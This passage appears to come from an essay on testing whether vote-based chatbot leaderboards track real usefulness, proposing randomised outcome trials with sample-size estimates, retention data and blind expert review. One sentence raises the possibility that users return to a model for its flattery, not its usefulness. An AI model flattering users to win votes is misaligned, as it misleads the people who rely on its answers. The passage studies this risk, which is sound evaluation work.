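The most direct test would be to assign people at random to a higher- or lower-ranked model and record the outcomes, such as whether a noisy neighbour turned the music down, a program still worked a month later, or a job application led to an interview. Researchers could then compare the models' ranking by success with their ranking by votes.

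If users succeed 60% of the time with one model and 70% with another, a trial with about 350 people per model has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 60% and 62%, the same chance of detection requires about 9,300 people per model. Such trials could therefore check whether the top models on a leaderboard beat those in the middle, but could rarely confirm the order of the top ten.

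Data on whether users return to a model is easier to collect, since companies already record who comes back. It would show whether a vote after one conversation predicts which models people choose over months. It can't separate usefulness from flattery, because people may return for either.

Expert review can catch mistakes that users miss. Experts could check a random sample of winning and losing answers for factual errors, missing warnings and invented details, without knowing which answer had won. Because experts often disagree about which answer is better overall, they should record specific faults instead of giving another preference. If the losing answers had as few errors as the winning ones, voters would be choosing on something other than accuracy. Researchers would still need to find out what happened to the people who used the answers to learn whether the quality voters preferred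 was useful.
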